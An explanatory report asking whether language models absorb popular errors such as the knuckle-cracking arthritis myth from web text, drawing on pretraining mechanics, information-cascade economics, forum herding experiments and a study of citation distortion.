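# Do language models inherit popular errors from the web and state them with confidence?

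## What does it mean for a model to inherit an error from a crowd?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by repeating that step. The model learns these likelihoods from a pretraining corpus, a large body of text that comes mostly from the web. People wrote most of that text, and they sometimes make the same mistakes. A false claim is a popular error in a body of text if the text repeats it more often than its correction. The question is whether models learn popular errors from the corpus and state them with confidence.

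An "error" here is a claim that doesn't match the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates truthfulness, which is asserting what is true, from honesty, which is asserting what the system believes. A model that repeats a popular error is untruthful whatever goes on inside it, so we don't need to settle the hard question of what a program could believe.

### Knuckles and arthritis

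The example throughout will be the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The medical evidence is against it, though the studies are small. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011) surveyed 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had had a hand X-ray. Knuckle crackers made up 18.0% of those with osteoarthritis of the hand and 23.2% of those without, a difference well within chance. They also multiplied daily cracks by years of the habit, and found no link between that total and the disease. Most respondents had some reason to have a hand X-rayed, and they answered from memory, so the study cannot settle the matter alone. But a review of the clinical evidence, *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), reached the same conclusion, with the caution that trying to pop a knuckle can injure soft tissue.

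The belief is plausible. As deWeber and colleagues point out, cracking a knuckle takes more force than the threshold at which cartilage damage can begin, and the collapse of gas bubbles in the joint resembles the process that wears down ships' propellers. Anyone who hears the noise could infer the damage without being told about it. It is unclear how the belief spread. The Columbian, a local newspaper in Washington State, presented it as a threat that mothers make to children, which hints that it spread as family advice but doesn't prove it. Nobody has shown that it spread by an information cascade, a situation in which a person does best to follow earlier people's choices regardless of their own evidence.

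The belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is a useful example because a language model has repeated it. Lin, Hilton and Evans reported in *TruthfulQA* (2021) that OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered "you may develop arthritis" when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Researchers have kept using the question, and it is the first worked example in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on cleaning up tests of truthfulness. The right answer therefore now appears in a fair amount of writing about AI, so the question is a good illustration but a rather poor test of a recent model.

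### How a claim gets into a model

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The model receives the opening of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is small if that probability was 90% and large if it was 1%. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty.

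Nothing in the penalty refers to truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus contains the same opening about knuckles many times over, and that 70% of the passages go on to assert the arthritis claim while 30% deny it. If the model gives the claim probability *p* and the denial the remainder, its average penalty is

−(0.7 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it comes to 0.61. A model that had somehow worked out the truth and gave the denial 99% would pay 3.23. So training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Real text is less tidy than this, because the surrounding words often reveal whether a rheumatologist or a schoolchild is writing, and a model can learn both continuations and keep the settings apart. Still, the arithmetic explains why Evans and colleagues put imitation of human text on the web on their list of techniques that may lead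 to untruthful AI.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models whose makers publish the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and the two shorter stages that complete the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Everything after that took about nine days.

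A model stores the sentence about knuckles across many parameters. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned what each kind of answer generally looks like, then made no visible progress for a while before they began to link particular birthplaces and employers to particular names. During the stall, they were forming the mechanism that recalls facts. Early in the network, a component called attention combines the tokens of a name into one representation. Later layers work like a lookup table, using that representation as the key and returning the facts associated with it. A late attention step then picks out the fact that the sentence calls for. By analogy, "knuckle cracking" would be the key and "arthritis" part of what comes back, although the experiment tested facts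 about people, not medical claims.

A model trained on a fact in one fixed sentence may memorise only that sentence, while training on many phrasings lets it use the fact in new sentences. Folk beliefs seem well suited to this kind of learning because people retell them in their own words.

Language models can learn false claims. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) further trained eight open models on invented claims, including one about a cure for a disease that does not exist, with ten paraphrases of each claim. The models learned to confirm a claim when asked whether it was true before they learned to produce it in answer to an open question. Saying that a model "has learned the claim" can therefore refer to recognition or to factual recall. Factual recall means answering a factual question from what the model learned in training, with no documents supplied.

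At this point the program is a base model, which completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token training on requests paired with good replies. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these, according to Barolo. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the training program adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimization, learns directly from the preferred and rejected replies, without a second model.

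This stage can undo a popular error if the people ranking the replies know better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, say that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also entrench an error that the rankers share. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of labelers as a limitation of the method. A labeler who thinks knuckle cracking is harmful will presumably prefer the reply that warns against it.

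### The hypothesis as a chain

A model inherits an error when it gives a false answer because its corpus contained that answer, and would not have given it had the corpus carried the correction as often instead. Lin and colleagues use the term imitative falsehood for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. Their contrasting case is GPT-3's attempt at 1241 × 123, which came out as 14812. No crowd ever insisted on that. To inherit an error *from a crowd* takes more, and the full hypothesis has five links:

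1. A crowd settles on a wrong claim.
2. People repeat the claim in text.
3. The text enters the pretraining corpus.
4. The model prefers the claim to its correction.
5. The model states the claim confidently.

No known study follows one false claim through all five, so it matters which link a given piece of evidence supports.

The best way to show that a crowd *settled* on a claim is an experiment in which some people answer alone, others answer after seeing earlier answers, and only the second group converges on a falsehood. People can also reach the same false belief independently. For example, people who have never discussed knuckle cracking might each infer from the noise that it does damage. These would be correlated errors (mistakes that many writers share, so that one wrong answer gathers support) rather than herding, which is making the same choice because others were seen to make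 it. The resulting text could look much the same, and the error would be in the corpus either way.

It is easy to miscount how often a text repeats an error. A page with the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis in its headline may exist to refute it, but a program that searches for the words will count the page as support. People also hold many beliefs that they never write down. If corrections of a belief outnumber assertions of it in a body of text, the belief is not a popular error in that text, however many people hold it. This may be true of the knuckle claim, since doctors and newspapers like to debunk it.

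Even an accurate count of how often a claim appears on the web would not show how often it appears in a training corpus. The makers of Olmo 3 removed duplicates across trillions of tokens and then repeated higher-quality documents, so a claim copied onto a thousand sites might enter once and a good reference page several times. Someone has to search the corpus to confirm that it contains the claim and to compare how often the claim and its correction appear. Outsiders can do this for Olmo 3, but generally not for the leading commercial models, because, as Barolo notes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the detailed composition of their data private.

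Comparing the probabilities a model gives to a popular claim and its correction can show which answer it prefers, but not why. Lin and colleagues warn that the syntax or style of a question can lead a model to give a false answer that its training text never encouraged. A convincing test would train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how often the claim and the correction appear. If the preference changes with those frequencies, the models are learning it from how common each answer is. Most of the hypothesis fails if they favour the correction even where it is in the minority. The result may also differ between a base model and the assistant built from it, so a finding about one is not enough to draw a conclusion about the other.

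Finally, confidence can mean how a model words its answer. GPT-3's "may develop arthritis" is already hedged, so this stock example is weaker evidence for the last link than it looks. Confidence can also mean the probability the model gives to the false answer, together with its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives to answers match how often those answers are right. A model that describes the claim as a common belief, or says it is unsure, breaks the last link even if it has absorbed the claim.

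### Three errors with other causes

A false answer from a chatbot is not by itself evidence that the model inherited a popular error. Models also guess at rare facts, repeat facts that have gone out of date, and copy errors from pages they find by live search. This report covers only popular errors.

A language model can inherit a popular error when its training text repeats that error often. This differs from guessing at a rare fact, which happens when the text contains too little about it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their analysis predicts such failures from the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning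 builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. The prediction assumes a training corpus with no errors, so it does not account for inherited ones. Asking the same question repeatedly helps to tell the two faults apart, since guesses tend to scatter over the 364 wrong dates while a popular error should stay the same. The test is rough because a model set always to pick its most probable token will also repeat a guess.

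An outdated fact was true when people wrote it down, so a model that repeats one is not evidence about the errors of crowds. It is still the case most similar to a popular error, because old text can outnumber new text just as a myth can outnumber its correction. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Llama 2 model from Meta that was asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026 and named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. The model may already contain the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), altering the internal activity of open-weight models at a single layer flipped the outdated answer in 72–85% of cases. Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed the old one when asked about it.

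A model with live search can repeat an error that appears on only one page. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, concerns a BBC journalist who published a blog post of invented facts that described him as a champion hot dog eater. He soon found ChatGPT and Google's AI products citing it as true. Gizmodo later reported that Google's answers had dropped the claim and that ChatGPT's seemed to have done so too. A search tool places what it finds directly in the text the model is working from, so the parameters need never have contained the claim. Switching off the search tool distinguishes this fault from an inherited error, because a model that still gives the false answer must be drawing on its training.

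## How can a crowd of reasonable people settle on a wrong answer?

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a crowd can settle on a wrong answer without anyone reasoning badly. In Banerjee's example, diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, A and B. Each initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51%), and each has a private signal, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on what others say or do. The first diner's signal favours A, so she chooses A. The second diner's signal favours B, but the two signals cancel out, so he relies on the initial 51% and also chooses A. Everyone after him is in the same position, so A fills up even if every signal but the first favoured B.

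Models of this kind concern how an error becomes popular in the first place. They show that careful people could settle on a wrong claim, but not that any particular belief arose this way.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of this work and gives a simplified version that is easy to calculate. Suppose a website asks whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and visitors answer yes or no in turn. The two answers start out equally likely. Each visitor has a private signal, perhaps an uncle's sore hands, that points to the truth with probability *p*, which is above one half and is set here to 0.6. Visitors see all the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and each wants to be right. A visitor who finds both answers equally likely goes with her own signal.

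Ann answers first and follows her signal, so Bob can work out her signal from her answer. If his signal agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, Bob's answer reveals his signal too.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob both said yes and that Carol's signal points to no. Each signal for yes multiplies the odds of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5, and each signal for no divides them by 1.5. With two signals for yes and one for no, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that yes is right, so Carol says yes. If her signal had pointed to yes, the chance would have been 77%. Carol is in an information cascade, because she would say yes whatever her signal was. Dan, who comes next, therefore learns nothing from her answer. Like Carol, he has only Ann's and Bob's signals and his own, so he says yes, and so does everyone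 after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel and Carol starts afresh as though she were first. It helps to take the visitors in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability *p*², and both have misleading ones with probability (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the next pair starts from scratch. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

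For *p* = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. The crowd ends up wrong about 31% of the time, however many people join it. A visitor who answered alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so seeing other people's answers helps a little. But if 101 visitors had answered without seeing one another's answers, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. The crowd uses almost none of the evidence its members have, because on average fewer than four people act on their own evidence before the cascade begins.

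The 2% figure assumes independent signals. If all 101 visitors judged by the same alarming noise, their votes would amount to a single signal, and the majority would be wrong 40% of the time, more often than in a cascade.

### How much evidence is in a long herd?

A thousand people in Carol's position add nothing to what Ann and Bob revealed. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general result the Two-Signal Principle. If there is a limit to how strong one person's evidence can be, the record of past choices never carries more evidence than two signals of that maximum strength. A choice can add at most one such signal, and only while the record is worth no more than one. After that, the record outweighs any one person's evidence, so people follow it regardless of their own signals and their choices add nothing.

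The order of the early signals therefore matters. If the first four signals are yes, yes, no, no, everybody says yes, but if the same four arrive as no, no, yes, yes, everybody says no. Economists call this path dependence. Letting the best-informed person go first can even make the crowd less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Bob does best to copy her whatever his own signal is, and the whole crowd ends up 61% accurate instead of 69%. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

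A cascade is also fragile, meaning that a small piece of public news can break it. However many visitors have answered yes, the odds of yes are still only 2.25 to 1. Suppose a public report, only as reliable as one visitor's signal, then points to no. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1. If the next visitor's own signal also points to no, the odds become even, and she follows her signal.

The knuckle belief may not be a simple cascade, because cascades are fragile and the published corrections should have been more than enough to break one. But this reasoning holds only if the news reaches everybody, and perhaps many believers never saw the corrections. If they did, something else must be sustaining the belief.

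### Does a forum fit the model?

Unlike people answering the yes-or-no poll, forum posters can write "probably" or "I doubt it" and explain themselves, which ought to help. In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that richer choices can restore learning. If each person states an exact probability and loses more the further it is from the truth, they do best to state exactly what they believe, and the next person can work out the evidence behind it. Even a few extra options help. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) gives an upper limit on how often rational people herd on the wrong answer. If the strongest private signal would make someone 95% sure, the limit is about 5% with two options and, by the paper's formula, about 1% with four evenly spaced ones.

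However, giving people more options doesn't always prevent wrong cascades. They still occur in Banerjee's full model, where people can pick any number between 0 and 1. A near miss earns nothing, so nobody adjusts an answer slightly to reflect slightly different evidence. Adding a middle option can also make things worse if people settle on it too early. And people can express degrees of belief in a forum reply but not in an upvote.

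Very strong private evidence can also correct the crowd. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that the crowd eventually gets the answer right if there is no upper limit on how convincing a private signal can be. However long the herd, there is some chance that the next person knows enough to contradict it, and others can infer that anyone who breaks with a long herd must have a good reason. On the knuckle question, that person might be a rheumatologist. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that she arrives soon, and a thread with fifty replies may be finished before she finds it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming evidence is extremely rare from one in which it doesn't exist.

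Seeing posters' reasons helps less than one might expect. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people often don't pass on all their reasons, especially those they got from someone else. Reading another person's evidence is much like having better evidence of one's own, which makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't rule them out. At *p* = 0.8, the formula still gives an error rate of about 6%.

But the effort of finding evidence makes the crowd less reliable. Suppose getting a private signal takes a few minutes, which Ann thinks is worthwhile. Bob can see that a contrary signal would at most leave him undecided between Ann's answer and his own. He would gain nothing by looking, so he copies Ann, and everyone after him does the same. The crowd's answer now rests on one person's evidence, and at *p* = 0.6 it is wrong 40% of the time. This seems to describe many idle questions on the web, where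 people can repeat an answer in seconds but would need an evening to find the medical literature.

Herding also depends on what a site displays. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck analysed in 2011 what happens when people see how many others adopted something, but not how many declined, and don't know how many chose before them. A herd can then form only in favour of adoption, and in a large population it almost certainly does, whether adoption is right or wrong. A site that shows likes but no dislikes comes close to these conditions. Dates and view counts would weaken the effect, because a reader who sees few likes on an old, much-viewed post can guess that many people passed it over.

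### When people count copies as evidence

The people in these models all know how much copying is going on. Eyster and Rabin drop that assumption. Their naive observers assume each earlier person acted on private evidence alone. When 100 people walk into Restaurant A one after another, a rational observer infers two private signals in its favour, while a naive observer infers 100. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the rational observer puts the odds that A is the better restaurant at 2.25 to 1, and the naive observer puts them at about 400 quadrillion to 1.

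Such a crowd can settle on a wrong answer even when its members have richer choices. Suppose again that each person states an exact probability. The third person counts Ann's signal twice, once from Ann's statement and once from Bob's, which already includes it. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, they can outweigh all the later ones. Eyster and Rabin simulated crowds whose members could receive signals of any strength and state their beliefs exactly. Under these conditions rational people always reach the truth eventually, but about 11% of the naive crowds became certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, the chance of giving the truth a probability of 5% or less was 11% in naive crowds and 0.2% in rational ones. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in the proof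 that naive beliefs always end in certainty, and filled it without changing the result.

Naive people can be worse off for having seen what others think. If the penalty for a wrong probability is the fourth power of the error, the naive crowd's average loss settles at about 1/9, while someone who ignored all evidence and always answered 50% would lose 1/16. Rational observers never do worse on average by watching others.

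For popular errors, the difference in confidence matters more. Rational people can't often be both confident and wrong. If two answers start out equally likely, the chance that a rational person becomes 99% sure of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99, no matter whom she has watched. The cascade in the knuckle poll is wrong 31% of the time, but anyone in it who does the arithmetic knows that the earlier answers are only 69% reliable. Something else must explain a crowd that is often *certain* of falsehoods, and double-counting is a good candidate. People who double-count presumably also write more confident text.

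Naivety may also explain why wrong answers persist. In Aislinn Bohren's 2016 model, some people act without seeing anyone else's choice, and the rest have to guess how common such people are. Those who badly underestimate the amount of copying become more confident as the herd grows, which makes a long herd harder to break. The knuckle belief looks more like this kind of herd than the fragile kind.

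Eyster and Rabin admit that total naivety is an extreme assumption, and laboratory subjects often follow others *less* than they should. They reply that the crowd goes wrong mainly because it gives too much weight to the earliest signals compared with later ones, and that this can happen even among people who rely fairly heavily on their own evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount fully for copying when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug. That seems right for the web, where a reader often can't tell which of twenty pages copied from which.

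### When people repeat what they don't believe

People may also repeat a claim for reasons unrelated to evidence. They judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more often others mention a danger, the more plausible it seems, and the more people mention it themselves. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe this cycle in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* and call it an availability cascade. They use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who deliberately try to start one to advance a cause.

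People learn from what others appear to believe, as Carol did when she said yes because she thought it was probably right. They also adjust what they say in public to stay on good terms with others. When this second motive dominates, the result is a reputational cascade, in which people go along with a claim, sometimes even when they think it is false, because dissent would hurt their social standing.

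The distinction matters for anything that learns from text, because text leaves out the doubts writers keep private. A reputational cascade could fill the web with a claim that few of its authors believe. It is also harder to reverse than an ordinary cascade, because weak contrary evidence doesn't remove the penalty for dissent. The reputational motive is a poor explanation for the belief that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, because nobody loses much standing by defending the habit. Availability is a more plausible explanation, because someone who knows a habitual knuckle cracker with arthritis will remember that example more easily than the many crackers with healthy hands.

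### Who will pay to check?

Someone has to produce the small piece of public evidence that can break a cascade. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) adds this step by letting each person in the queue pay for a public test after seeing the earlier choices and her own signal. The test can only prove the claim true, and whoever finds the proof earns a reward such as prestige. If the test finds nothing, the claim may be false or the test may have missed the proof.

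A person who thinks a claim is about 50% likely to be true tests it because the result could change her answer. A person who is already fairly sure of the claim may test it for the reward, even though no result would change her answer. Between these two levels of belief, there can be a range where nobody tests. In one worked example, people test if they put the chance that the claim is true between 47% and 60% or above 70%, but not between 60% and 70%.

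Checking doesn't guarantee correction. As long as each test has a cost, the total number of tests is finite, and a failed test can shift the crowd's belief to a point where nobody will ever test again. An earlier version of the work, *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (2025), had a more hopeful result. Under a simple condition on cost and reward, any wrong cascade at the edge of the cascade range would have some chance of being overturned. The 2026 version stresses that a chance of finding proof today does not mean that proof will ever be found.

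False claims of harm are particularly hard to correct with a one-sided test, because finding no harm is inconclusive. Researchers who look for damage from knuckle cracking and find none have this kind of result. In the model, a failed test can strengthen belief in the claim. If only people whose private evidence points to harm run tests, everyone can infer that evidence from their decision to test. When such evidence is right 60% of the time, a failed test raises public belief in the harm if the test would have detected real harm less than a third of the time.

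## Do people on online forums follow one another into error?

People on forums do copy one another's votes. The best evidence is a five-month randomised experiment on a social news site where users vote each other's comments up or down (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Social Influence Bias*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. Because the votes were random, any later difference between the groups must come from how users reacted to them.

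The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the next person to see an untouched one. The advantage accumulated, and the up-voted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Down-voted comments did not have a matching loss. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users joined in with the down-vote and others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

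At least part of the effect came from people voting differently from how they otherwise would have, rather than from the extra vote attracting people who vote generously. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users many times. An extra vote of either kind drew more voting overall, but there was little sign that it drew a different sort of voter, and the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users.

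The experiment measured ratings, and nobody checked whether the comments were true. An up-vote can mean that the voter found a comment funny or agreed with its side of an argument, so the result doesn't show that the site's users came to believe anything false. It does suggest that a false comment may keep the lead it gains from a lucky early up-vote, and that a true comment tends to recover from an unlucky down-vote. A lead of 25% is much milder than the runaway herding in the cascade model.

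The effect also varied by subject. According to MIT News, up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The split doesn't neatly separate matters of opinion from other subjects, since business stories showed herding and economics stories didn't. The sociologist Duncan Watts questioned whether the favourable bias was specific to this one site, where users tended to vote up anyway.

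On many forums, votes affect where a comment appears on the page. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes how Reddit, a large discussion site, scores a post by subtracting down-votes from up-votes and can list posts and comments by score. An early up-vote can move a comment up the page, where more people will read it and vote on it. This would help the comment even if no reader cared what the others thought.

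### People copy less than they should

Laboratory experiments can test for error directly, because the experimenter knows the right answer and what each participant has privately seen. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), participants guessed in turn which of two urns was in use. Each saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses, and a correct guess earned money. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made copying the rational choice. But when the private draw contradicted the cascade, participants went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time.

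Later experiments confirmed this stubbornness. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them. Participants who want to be right should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1, and when following others was the better choice, they usually kept to their own signal.

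That last finding turned out to be too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it themselves. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in their comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used the true values and analysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the same experiments. Participants followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide. The average participant switched when the chance that her signal was wrong reached 61%. Carol, the third visitor in the knuckle poll, faced a chance of 60%, so a real person in her position would have been about equally likely to follow the others or her own signal.

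People also tend to discount other people's evidence outside urn experiments. In three experiments reported in *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people gather information separately and then share it. Participants gave substantially less weight to their partner's information than to equally relevant information they had found themselves. They did so even when they saw their partner's information directly, so poor communication can't be the whole explanation.

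Sticking to one's own signal tends to hurt the individual but help the crowd, because it reveals that signal to everyone who comes after. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports urn games with lines of 20 or 40 people, longer than those in earlier experiments. The standard theory predicts that a cascade lasts to the end of the line, but only 25 of the 322 lines contained one that did. In the rest, someone broke the cascade, and 84% of the time that person held a signal that contradicted it. The people behind could learn from this, and when a new cascade replaced the old one, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

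Stubbornness also counts against the idea that crowds become certain of falsehoods by double-counting, or treating copies as fresh evidence. *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by asking participants to state a belief about the value of a good after seeing a private signal and everyone's earlier statements. Their behaviour fitted a model of overconfidence but not the double-counting model. One experiment doesn't rule out double-counting on the web, where copies are much harder to recognise, but it makes the idea less certain than it would seem from the arithmetic alone.

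Participants in the urn game are each given a signal, and they know that everyone else has one too. A forum reader who wonders about her knuckles may have no evidence at all, and then she has no signal of her own to be stubborn about. The laboratory results are therefore most reassuring about topics on which many readers know something.

### When seeing other answers makes a crowd worse

A crowd can lose accuracy without a strict cascade. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people for factual estimates and let some of them revise after seeing others' answers. The answers moved closer together but no closer to the truth, which ended up towards the edge of their range. An observer might mistake this growing agreement for a sign that the crowd was learning.

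Whether people follow one another into error seems to depend on what they see of other people's answers. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects. Before answering, some participants saw the crowd's running answer, some the three latest answers, and some three answers from the most confident people, while a control group saw nothing. Crowds did worse than the control group only when people saw the running answer, which is the condition closest to a forum that displays a score.

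Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, studied questions with two possible answers, which is closer to the knuckle poll. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions, either alone or one after another with the earlier votes in view. On the 25 questions that most people got right when alone, the eight groups without influence produced 179 correct majorities out of 200, according to the session counts in their appendix. With influence, there were 160. But individual votes were more accurate on average when people could see earlier ones.

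Social influence can make individual votes more accurate on average while making majority votes less accurate. For example, if eight people in each of ten groups of twelve are right when they answer alone, two thirds of the votes are correct, and so is every majority. If people then see one another's answers, eight groups might end with eleven correct votes each and the other two with only two each. More than three quarters of the votes would then be correct, but two of the ten majorities would be wrong. Influence makes members of a group more likely to err together, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

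### Why some wrong majorities recover

In 2019 Arnout van de Rijt argued that crowds usually correct themselves even when people lean towards the popular option. This requires people to choose a wrong answer less often than its current share of the votes. If 80% of the votes so far are wrong but only 75% of new voters choose the wrong answer, its share shrinks, and later voters become less likely to choose it.

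Frey and van de Rijt's appendix contains a model that gives the point at which this fails. Let *d* be the proportion of people who get a question wrong when alone, *p* the proportion of earlier votes that are right, and *s* the strength of social influence. The next person's odds of answering correctly are

((1 − *d*)/*d*) × e^(*s*(2*p* − 1)).

When the crowd is evenly split, the second factor is 1, and people vote as they would alone. At *s* = 3, a unanimous crowd multiplies or divides the odds by about 20.

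Suppose 40% of people get a question wrong alone, and a bad start has left only 19% of the votes correct. If the strength of influence, *s*, is 3, the next person has a 19% chance of being right, so the correct share tends to stay at 19%. At *s* = 2.5 the chance is 24%, and the correct share rises until it settles at about 93%. When the question is easier, the crowd can recover under stronger influence. If only 30% of people get it wrong alone, the crowd recovers at *s* = 3, and a wrong majority becomes stable only at higher values, for example *s* = 4.

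An online version of the experiment, with 100 people answering each question, gave results consistent with the model. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a mistaken early majority was still in place after 100 votes.

All of this concerns questions that most people get right when alone, but many popular errors may involve questions that most people get wrong. In the laboratory experiment, 63% of people answering alone said that Helen of Troy was the wife of Agamemnon (it was Menelaus). Copying may even help on such questions. In the online groups of 100, the majority was right 9% of the time without influence and 30% of the time with it. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes led later people to notice what they would otherwise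 have missed. The smaller online groups showed no such benefit, and participants saw only a handful of these questions. But according to Simoiu and colleagues, Asher Koriat found in 2015 that discussion made groups less accurate on questions that most members got wrong.

If most people would infer from the noise alone that cracking their knuckles does damage, this error is the same kind as the one about Helen of Troy. It would be popular because people's errors are correlated even when they don't see one another's answers, so removing the vote counts from every forum would do little about it.

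### Popularity as a reason to believe

People can vote for a claim without believing it. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* (Orticio, Martí and Kidd, 2022) measured belief directly. Participants read 30 statements based on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the claim that masks harm the people who wear them. They rated how likely each was to be true and guessed how many people in 100 believed it. Later they rated the statements again after seeing how many of ten survey respondents believed each one. For half the statements, this number roughly matched the participant's own guess. For the other half, it showed 40 percentage points more support for the unfounded belief than the participant had guessed.

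Ratings of the statements that looked more popular than expected rose by 5.4 points out of 100, against 0.5 points for the others. A second experiment presented the survey numbers as part of a memory test, so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose, and found rises of 6.6 and 1.2 points. The effect is small for such a large change in apparent popularity, but participants saw no argument or evidence for the claims and started out sceptical. Orticio and colleagues reported a median starting rating of 7% in *Beliefs are most swayed by social prevalence under uncertainty* (2021), an earlier report on the first experiment. Belief rose significantly for 27 of the 30 statements, and most where people had been least sure.

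People are probably less sure about the knuckle claim than about whether the earth is flat, so a page of likes might shift their views more, though this is an extrapolation. Participants gave their new ratings right after seeing the numbers, so the experiments don't show whether the change lasted or whether anyone later repeated the claims.

### A claim that spread by citation

It is easier to trace how people repeat an unfounded claim in scientific papers than on forums, because scientists have to cite their sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through 242 papers. The claim was that in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, the muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it.

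Ten of the papers had data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Across three of those six, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Nobody refuted the critical results, but other authors left them out. So did the laboratory behind the supportive papers, although it had produced two of the critical papers itself.

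Review articles did much to spread the claim. By 2007 the literature contained 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones, and 95% of the citation chains passed through four reviews by the same research group. Some papers also stated as fact that the protein builds up before other damage appears, but cited papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations supporting that point, nine were to papers that didn't mention it.

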